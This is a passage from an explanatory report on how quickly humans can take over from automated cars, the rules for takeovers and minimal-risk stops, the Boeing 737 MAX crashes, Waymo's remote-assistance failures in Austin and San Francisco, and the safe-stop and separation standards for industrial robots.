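There is less agreement on how much time is enough. The 11 studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend from 5 to 15 seconds. Six of them favoured the longest time they tested, which shows that shorter times were worse but not that the longest was sufficient. Wan and Wu (2018) tested times of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable. Huang and Pitts (2022) warn that drivers may dismiss a very early request to take over as a false alarm. However, older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan (2020) preferred 45 seconds to 15.

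Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget suits every driver. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need in each situation and then add a buffer. In the studies they compare, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on predicting a driver's response, and some signals that might make this possible, such as heart rate, are still in early testing.

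### How many drivers would be too late?

Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, so a time allowance based on the average is too short for slower drivers. Li and colleagues (2018) measured older drivers who were reading when they received a low-urgency request to take over. Their mean takeover time was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds across drivers.

If those times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail on one side, about 8% of such drivers would take more than 7 seconds and about 1% more than 10. These times cover only the driver's first action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that drivers needed at least 4 more seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a limit the researchers had chosen. If drivers have 10 seconds in total, that leaves at most 6 for the takeover itself, and about 16% of the older drivers would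 take longer.

These shares are rough and could be too high, because drivers who had plenty of time would probably have hurried if they had seen an obstacle. They could also be too low for ordinary use, because people in experiments are usually awake and expecting something to happen, and reported averages leave out anyone who never responds. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages cannot establish a safe time budget.

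Simulators add to the uncertainty, because only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Drivers may react more slowly in a simulator because a crash there hurts nobody, but repeated trials give them practice and make them faster. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies and found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers nothing else to do. Only eight of the 36 studies reported a crash rate. Researchers who included a distracting task usually made it compulsory, so the results are weak evidence of what drivers would choose to do. A session of an hour or two also cannot reproduce months of uneventful commuting.

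Takeover times recorded on real roads are shorter but no more representative. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected from four manufacturers. Those cars were being tested with safety drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a tablet would take over.

### UN Regulation 157

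Regulators have had to choose a number anyway. UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems in Europe, Japan and other places that apply it, and this approval is the main legal route to market there for conditional automation. The version in force since January 2023, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows these systems at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

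A takeover under the regulation goes as follows:

1. The car issues a transition demand, a visual signal accompanied by sound, vibration or both. At the same moment, its own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving.
2. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it normally does not stop.
3. Within 4 seconds, the warning becomes more insistent and includes something the driver can feel, such as vibration or a tug of the brakes.
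4. The driver takes over, for example by gripping the wheel while visibly paying attention to the road.
5. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it brings itself to a stable stop with its hazard lights on. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand before doing so.

How early the car must issue a takeover demand depends on the reason for it. If an event is known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unforeseen problem, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

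At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second, so it travels about 144 metres before the warning must escalate and about 361 metres in 10 seconds. Under the regulation, the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared during the manoeuvre. Stopping at that rate takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. A car that held its speed for the full 10 seconds would therefore have to issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit.

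These 10 seconds are the minimum wait before the car begins to stop, and the driver may have less time than that before a hazard. If a collision becomes imminent during the wait, the car must brake or swerve by itself, unlike in many simulator experiments, where it hits the obstacle unless the driver acts. The protection is weaker in a severe failure, such as a loss of power or of the brakes. The car may then start to stop immediately, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet all the requirements.

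The car must also check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movement. Each sign can be up to 30 seconds old. The car can then give warnings for up to 15 seconds before it must issue a transition demand, and it must wait at least 10 more seconds before beginning an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre. A car could therefore comply with the rules and still be moving at full speed 55 seconds after its driver fell asleep, having travelled about two kilometres. This is tolerable only because the car is supposed to handle the driving alone throughout.

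The regulation also requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. Systems that work above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. Systems limited to 60 km/h or less may stop in their lane, and faster ones may do so too if they find nowhere safer.

### Newer rules and the cars on sale

In June 2026 a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Draft Regulation 185, the part that would work alongside Regulation 157, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the draft will take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so the earliest it could take effect is the end of January 2027.

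According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft relies less on fixed tests to prove safety and more on the maker's safety management, monitoring of cars in use and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. This approach suits takeovers because no single takeover time is well supported, but it also makes regulators rely more on their own ability to judge a maker's evidence.

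The new rules would cover systems with or without a person as a fallback. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for interpreting the rules, says that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe location. Regulation 157 would remain, but a proposed amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt from it lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation.

China's mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, goes further in specifying how the car must stop. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. If the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim for the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

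Few customers have been able to buy cars with conditional (Level 3) automation. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h, and BMW followed in 2024 with a system limited to 60 km/h. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, citing weak demand and high costs. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for trials on specified roads at up to 50 km/h for one and 80 km/h for the other. At such speeds a car travels much less far during a takeover, for example 167 metres in 10 seconds at 60 km/h.

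### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after Boeing and regulators had relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. The crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

Both Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor was wrong on both flights. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, and could start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement, counter it and, if it persisted, switch off the motor that drove the stabiliser. A US House committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, put the assumed reaction time at four seconds.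 It also revealed that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

The NTSB explained much of the difference in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement in isolation, without the sensor fault that would cause it. In the real cockpits, the same fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about unreliable airspeed and altitude readings. The pilots had to work out which of these problems was real and which needed attention first.

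The pilots' first reaction may not have been slow. The captain of the Indonesian flight countered MCAS more than 20 times, but neither pilot identified the cause or switched off the stabiliser motor. The day before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and took more than three minutes to recognise the problem, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. They landed safely. The crew of the Ethiopian flight did switch off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand.

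Boeing's changes reduced the need for a fast diagnosis. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each genuine event, and it cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can counter with the control column. Regulators also required new training, but a pilot who forgets it no longer faces repeated nose-down pushes caused by a single bad sensor.

### More time or no takeover

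Supporters of longer time budgets can point out that people still handle some situations better than cars do, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road. A person who takes over can also keep the journey going, while a car that stops may block traffic. Zhang and colleagues recommend developing longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, since better alarms gain little time. That would help with a queue beyond the next bend. But at 130 km/h, each extra second of warning requires another 36 metres of reliable detection, so a 15-second budget requires about 540 metres, and no amount of warning helps if the driver is unconscious.

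Level 4 cars do not rely on a person to take over, so safety no longer depends on how quickly the slowest driver reacts. However, they require backup steering, braking and sensing that still work after a failure, and their self-driving is often limited to fewer roads.

Stopping is also not always safe. Unlike many industrial robots, a car on a motorway cannot reduce the danger just by halting where it is. Both BlueCruise crashes killed people in or beside cars that had stopped in a traffic lane, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

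The evidence favours making the car deal with anything that could cause a crash within a few seconds, because even 10 seconds' warning would be too little for some alert drivers. Requests to take over make more sense for events the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, as long as the car parks somewhere safe if the driver ignores the request. Someone must then decide how the car gets moving again, and must do so remotely if there is no driver on board.

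## How many vehicles can remote staff support?

In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 driverless cars and about 70 people on duty at any time to help them, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one person for every 43 cars. Nobody could watch 43 cars the way a safety driver watches one, and Waymo doesn't expect its staff to. Each agent handles a request from one car, usually within seconds, then takes the next from anywhere in the fleet. Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often cars need help, how long each request takes and how many cars need help at the same time.

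### Advice, driving and emergency response

In remote assistance, a distant person advises a driverless vehicle without steering it, while a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link. A third job, emergency response, includes talking to passengers and police after a crash and arranging a tow truck.

Much of the public information about remote support comes from letters that seven US companies wrote in response to Senator Edward Markey's questions of February 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can give a truck information but cannot operate it. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still be able to pull over safely.

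When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which software passes to an available agent with the right certificate. The agent may simply check whether the cabin is clean, or may suggest a path around an obstacle. The car then compares the advice with what its own sensors detect, and can follow, delay or reject it. In one example from Waymo's letter, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

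Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police. The team also has a tool that moves a stopped car forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, to get it from a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff drive a robotaxi themselves as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. According to Tesla's letter, this lets staff move a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for someone to reach it.

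Remote assistants don't have to stay alert through uneventful hours, but like a driver looking up from a tablet, they have to judge a scene in seconds without having seen the minute before it. They also see only the scenes that a car refers to them, so they cannot catch a mistake that the car's software has not detected.

### What the companies disclosed

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the letters and the companies' answers to follow-up questions. The delays in this table are one-way signal times between car and agent, in milliseconds (ms).

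| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
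| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

Markey's office considers these delays a serious risk. It cites research suggesting that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard gives a limit for remote assistance. A car moves 1.3 metres in 300 ms at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph. That matters if someone is steering remotely, but much less if the car is driving itself, because the agent needs several seconds to read the scene anyway. The extra 100 ms from the Philippines adds little to that.

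Staff qualifications are a better reason to worry about overseas centres. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and they must hold a Philippine driving licence but don't need an American one. Waymo says it trains them in local road rules and recertifies all its agents every six months.

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count would mean little, because its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. The reasons for requests have therefore changed, but these percentages don't show whether there are fewer requests. Markey's office says the refusals hide how autonomous the vehicles are.

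Waymo's point about raw counts is reasonable, but it could instead publish how many requests keep a car waiting and for how long. Those figures would help a city judge the risk of blocked streets much better than raw counts would. Waymo also declined to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had had no such incidents.

### A wrong answer in Austin

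Remote assistance can fail because an agent gives bad advice. The NTSB described one such case in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so other drivers had to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

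The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March, and its findings may change. The account does not explain why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old images. Neither seems likely to explain the answer, because the agent worked in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly hide signals that were on before the car sent its question.

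The Austin case shows a limit to Waymo's main safeguard, the car's ability to reject advice. This works well for a suggested path, because the sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. In Austin, the car needed a fact that its software was unsure of, so it had little basis for overruling the agent's answer. A safer design could require a second agent to confirm every "no", because a wrong "no" could kill a child, whereas a wrong "yes" delays an empty car by a minute.

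Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so the Waymo did no worse than they did. But a fault in a fleet's software or procedures can recur in every car. By 24 November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses and had asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply.

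Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December because of a software defect that could let cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo said that it had updated every car by mid-November, but most of the known incidents happened after that. In November 2026 the regulator therefore opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymos to examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). If some of them followed an agent's wrong answer, as in January, changing the driving software alone may not prevent more.

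### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a car that has made such a request waits until an agent deals with it.

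In its summary of a public hearing in March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

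The total is doubtful because, according to Waymo, only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 p.m. The higher figure may count stoppages instead of cars, since one car could stall at several junctions. Waymo could resolve this, but it gave neither the number of stalled cars nor a timeline at a commission conference in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) told the commission that the overall effect on emergency services and traffic was hard to measure.

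The surge also slowed Waymo's telephone line for police and firefighters. The city's emergency managers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to their director's testimony at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

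Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars did behave as Waymo had designed them to, but the design was part of the problem because it allowed a car to stay in a traffic lane until a person answered.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether such a car meets the definition of Level 4, which requires a vehicle to be able to reach a stable stop by itself. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he accepts the label for a car that keeps moving safely while it waits for advice, or that reaches a minimal risk condition. For four years he has pressed SAE to set a minimum standard for that condition, so that merely pausing in traffic would not qualify.

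### Why an average ratio fails

A calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can build up. The average number of busy agents is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average seconds each request takes, divided by 3,600. The request rates below are invented because the companies keep theirs secret.

Suppose a fleet makes 3,000 requests an hour and each takes an agent 30 seconds. That keeps 25 agents busy, so a staff of 70 has ample spare capacity. If a blackout raises the rate to 12,000 an hour, the work requires 100 agents. Seventy agents can answer only 8,400 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 3,600 every hour. A car that joins the queue after one hour will wait about 26 minutes, and one that joins after two hours will wait about 51. Even if the rate returns to normal after the first hour, the agents will need another 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

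A manager would see no sign of this in months of normal service. When cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a parked lorry or a burst pipe, their requests are mostly spread out over time. If requests arrive at random and keep 25 agents busy on average, the number busy will typically vary by about 5 in either direction, so all 70 agents would almost never be busy at once.

A blackout removes this protection because every car in the area meets the same problem at the same time. This can overload staff even if only part of the fleet is affected. If 800 cars each request confirmation once every four minutes, staff receive 12,000 requests an hour.

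The calculation probably understates the number of staff needed. Agents take longer to assess a jammed junction than an open one, and at 60 seconds per request the same surge would require 200 agents. Stalled cars also block others, which may then need help too. The 70 people on duty at Waymo are not interchangeable, because each can handle only the tasks they are certified for.

Keeping 100 agents on duty all year would leave 75 of them idle most of the time, so companies have good reason to reduce the number of requests during a surge. Zoox tells Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and can call in more staff or run fewer robotaxis. That could prevent a queue if Zoox acts early enough, but a car already stuck at a junction would still need help from an agent.

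Fleet growth makes the problem more pressing. Claims Journal cites reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000, which would need about 470 agents at the February ratio. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car because software improvements have reduced requests per mile. That may well be true on an ordinary day, but it is less reassuring for an emergency the software has never handled, with several times as many cars in the same city.

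### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo's most direct remedy was to reduce how often its cars request confirmation from remote agents. It had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began giving every car information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross junctions with unpowered traffic lights more decisively. This reduces the requests that caused the queue, but it also removes a human check. The change is good only if agents were nearly always confirming what the car would have done anyway. Waymo has the records to check this.

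Waymo also told the March hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote staff to cars or when it would have more capacity. In May, at the request of the utilities commission's staff, Waymo supplied more information on how it protects riders during disruptions, according to a letter from the commission (Huneycutt, 2026).

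California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, adopted new rules in April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. They also allow police to send a manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several measures that address what went wrong in the blackout:

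- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars electronically, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.
- First responders must have access to a manual override so that they can move a car themselves.
- Remote drivers and assistants must meet standards for licences and training.
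- Companies must report when their vehicles become immobilised.

The 30-second rule would have made the 53-minute hold a clear violation. To comply during a surge, a company will probably need dedicated hotline staff. The electronic closures would replace the mayor's phone call with a formal procedure. But the two-minute limit applies to sending the order, not to clearing the street, and a car that is boxed in or waiting for an agent may be unable to follow the order.

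The manual override is useful as a last resort. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that first responders struggled to move stalled cars during the blackout. However, city officials and Waymo agree that companies already rely too much on firefighters and police to move them.

None of these measures shows in advance that a company can cope with a surge. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could cut power, block roads and damage the mobile network at once. California's rules give the DMV a basis to ask for such proof, because a company's safety case must cover its operations as well as its hardware and software. A drill in which hundreds of cars request help at the same time would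 be more convincing than a staffing ratio.

Germany regulates remote staff more closely. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate a vehicle and approve manoeuvres. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must put itself in a minimal risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and wait for approval. The car must always refuse an instruction that would endanger someone, and it must stop safely if the radio link fails. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. The law does not set how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee, so vehicles in a German fleet could also end up queuing for a decision.

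The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and is working on a bill, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### When a car does not ask for help

Waymo tells its critics that the car always does the driving and that remote agents only advise it. In support, it reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. This is strong evidence against the idea that the cars are unsafe without someone watching them. But Waymo made the comparison itself, and a crash rate does not include the harm done when a stationary robotaxi holds up an ambulance.

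Recent events on California's freeways raise a different doubt. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a stretch of US 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were driving slowly to hold back the traffic behind them. Officers do this, for example, so that someone can clear debris from the road ahead. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions a widely shared video of the attempt, filmed by another driver.

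The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state from 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers both testing and paid rides, and will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo had already suspended freeway rides once, in May, after its cars entered construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software and resumed the rides in late July, according to Popa (2026) in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. The company points out that the November incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries. It has paused freeway rides in all its other markets too, but still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

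More remote staff might not have prevented any of this. An agent can help only if the car's software detects something unusual, and software that classifies a closed lane as open would not request help. Waymo could have someone watch every freeway trip, but that would bring back the tedious monitoring that remote assistance avoids. A person hundreds of miles away would also have to spot the mistake and stop a car travelling at freeway speed.

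## What makes an emergency stop safe?

An emergency stop protects people only if it leaves the machine in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without harming anyone. A car stopped in a traffic lane is often not in a safe state. Most factory robots are easier to stop safely, but their safe state still depends on what they are holding and how they stay upright.

### What happens when the power goes off

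An electric robot arm bolted to the floor is the simplest case. When it loses power, brakes in its joints clamp shut and the arm stays where it is. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes in its manual for inspectors that electric robots stop faster and more safely than those driven by air or hydraulic fluid. If a hydraulic line bursts, the loss of pressure can drop the arm on a worker.

An arm carrying an engine block needs more than brakes, because a gripper that relies on power to stay closed would let go when the power is cut. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers machines sold there, requires that nothing a machine holds can fall or fly off, even in a power failure. A gripper that is closed by a spring and opened by power would meet this requirement. But a machine that has caught someone's hand needs to release it, so the regulation also requires an emergency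 stop to trigger protective movements where necessary, such as moving two rollers apart.

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls over if someone cuts the power. A robot 1.7 metres tall could hit anyone within about 1.7 metres of its feet, including the person who pressed the stop button. To stop safely, the robot has to crouch or lie down before it loses power.

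Some medical devices endanger patients when they stop. A patient who cannot breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes if a ventilator stops. The patient is safe only if breathing continues by other means, so hospitals rely on backup batteries, alarms and staff who can squeeze air into the lungs with a hand-held bag.

Whether to stop an insulin pump depends on the patient's blood sugar. Stopping it is sensible when blood sugar is dangerously low, and some pumps do this automatically. But people with type 1 diabetes who use a pump usually have no long-acting insulin in their body, so if the pump stays off, acids can build up in their blood to a dangerous level within hours.

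### Three stop categories

The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of the company's robot arms.

| Category | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | The machine may coast or leave its planned path |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | The motors and their controls must still work |
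| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and the power stays on | A fault could set the machine moving again |

A lower category number does not mean a safer stop. Category 0 is useful when the motor controls may have failed, but a heavy saw blade could stop sooner under category 1 because the motor actively slows it.

The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* page allows categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, but not category 2, which leaves the power on. This makes a balancing robot hard to stop safely, because it needs power to stay standing. Having the robot crouch before switching off would fit category 1, but only if it still works well enough to crouch.

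### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, while a protective stop is automatic. Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*, a guide from a maker of motors and drives, specifies that one person's action must be enough to trigger an emergency stop. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, an extract from a manual by the robot maker ABB, describes how sensors that detect a person can trigger a protective stop through the robot's safety inputs. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

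Emergency stop buttons and automatic safeguards differ most in speed. If an arm is moving at 1 metre per second and a worker takes one second to notice the danger and hit the button, the arm travels a metre before it begins to brake. A light beam across the cell entrance can trigger a stop before anyone gets near the arm. This is why the Machinery Regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

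The regulation also requires that the button work in every operating mode and that the stop command remain in force until someone deliberately resets the button. Resetting it must only permit a restart, not cause one.

A person programming a robot may have to stand inside the fence with the power on. They hold an enabling device, a switch that lets the robot move only while they keep it in the right position. Pressing the switch must not by itself start a movement. *Industrial robots*, guidance from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers, says that robots built since February 2007 may use only the three-position type. The robot can move when the switch is in the middle position, and stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder. This protects people who drop what they are holding when frightened as well as those who clench their fist.

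OSHA also recommends limiting the robot to 250 millimetres per second during programming. If the programmer takes half a second to react, the arm moves 12.5 centimetres before the switch has any effect.

### Why the stop circuit is separate

An emergency stop must still work when the fault is in the robot's own software. The software that plans its movements is complex and may change often. An error that makes the software swing the arm towards a worker could also keep it from carrying out a stop command.

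Engineers connect stop buttons and safety sensors to a separate circuit that can cut power to the motors without going through the planning software. Because this circuit does very little, they can test it thoroughly. They commonly give it two channels, so that one broken wire doesn't disable the stop.

Under the Machinery Regulation, this separation must ensure that errors in the control logic don't create a hazard and that nothing prevents the machine from stopping after a stop command. The regulation also requires that machines that learn not act outside their defined task and space, and that neither they nor their operators change settings in a way that creates a hazard. A separate circuit still depends on its own inputs, so it won't stop the robot if no sensor covers the place where a worker is standing and nobody presses a button.

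### How much distance a robot needs

Some jobs require people and robots to share a space. One way to protect people is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors measure how close they are and the robot slows down or stops before anyone gets too near. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. COVR's *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* takes this definition from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, and notes that the distance can be fixed or variable.

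For constant speeds, and with simplified symbols, the 2016 formula is:

S = vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣ × Tᵣ + B + C + Z

Here is an example in which a person and a robot are moving towards each other.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| vₕ × (Tᵣ + Tₛ) | Person's speed multiplied by the system's reaction time plus the robot's stopping time | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) = 0.64 m |
| vᵣ × Tᵣ | Robot's speed multiplied by the reaction time, before braking begins | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
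| B | Distance the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C + Z | Allowances for how far a person can reach in before detection (C) and for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot (Z) | 0.30 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m |

The person's own movement accounts for more than half of the total distance. Slowing the robot to 0.25 metres per second reduces the distance to about 0.61 metres if it brakes equally hard, mainly because it needs less time to stop. These distances are based on a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The original example would require 1.75 metres if the person were running at 3 metres per second.

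The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) moved most of its 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, into ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. The separation distance now has its own binding annex, which designers must use instead of the 2016 formula.

Another standard, ISO 13855, covers the distance between safeguards and hazards in general. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from its 2024 edition:

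S = (K × T) + D + Z

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the total time to detect the person and stop the machine. D (written D_DS in the standard) is how far the person can reach past the sensor's boundary. Z covers measurement errors and other supplements. With the figures above, K × T is again 0.64 metres. When a designer measures S from the edge of the space the robot can reach, the robot's own movement needs no separate term.

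The allowances can matter more than the robot's speed. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) calculates the required distance for a robot monitored from above by a camera or scanner, with a total stopping time of 0.3 seconds. A sensor that can detect objects 55 millimetres wide should detect an upper arm, and the required distance is 0.97 metres. One that detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more might miss an outstretched arm, so the distance rises to 1.45 metres. With a detection threshold of 200 millimetres, it is 1.58 metres.

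In those three cases, the allowances for reach and sensor errors range from 0.49 to 1.10 metres, so the 0.30 metres in the first example looks too low. With DGUV's allowances, that example's total would rise from 1.19 metres to between 1.38 and 1.99 metres.

Designers also have to check which edition of ISO 13855 they use. ISO 10218-2 cites the 2010 edition and specifies that only that edition applies, although a newer one now exists. According to DGUV, the 2010 edition did not describe the extra distance to add for measurement errors and uncertain positions. A designer who leaves it out could place a sensor too close to the hazard.

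A larger zone is not always safer in practice. In DGUV's studies, cautious workers kept extra distance from the zone, while others were willing to set off the sensor if this hardly affected production. DGUV recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard, because a zone that juts into a natural walking route gives people a reason to bypass it. Floor markings combined with warning areas reduced accidental entries.

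### Four robot accidents

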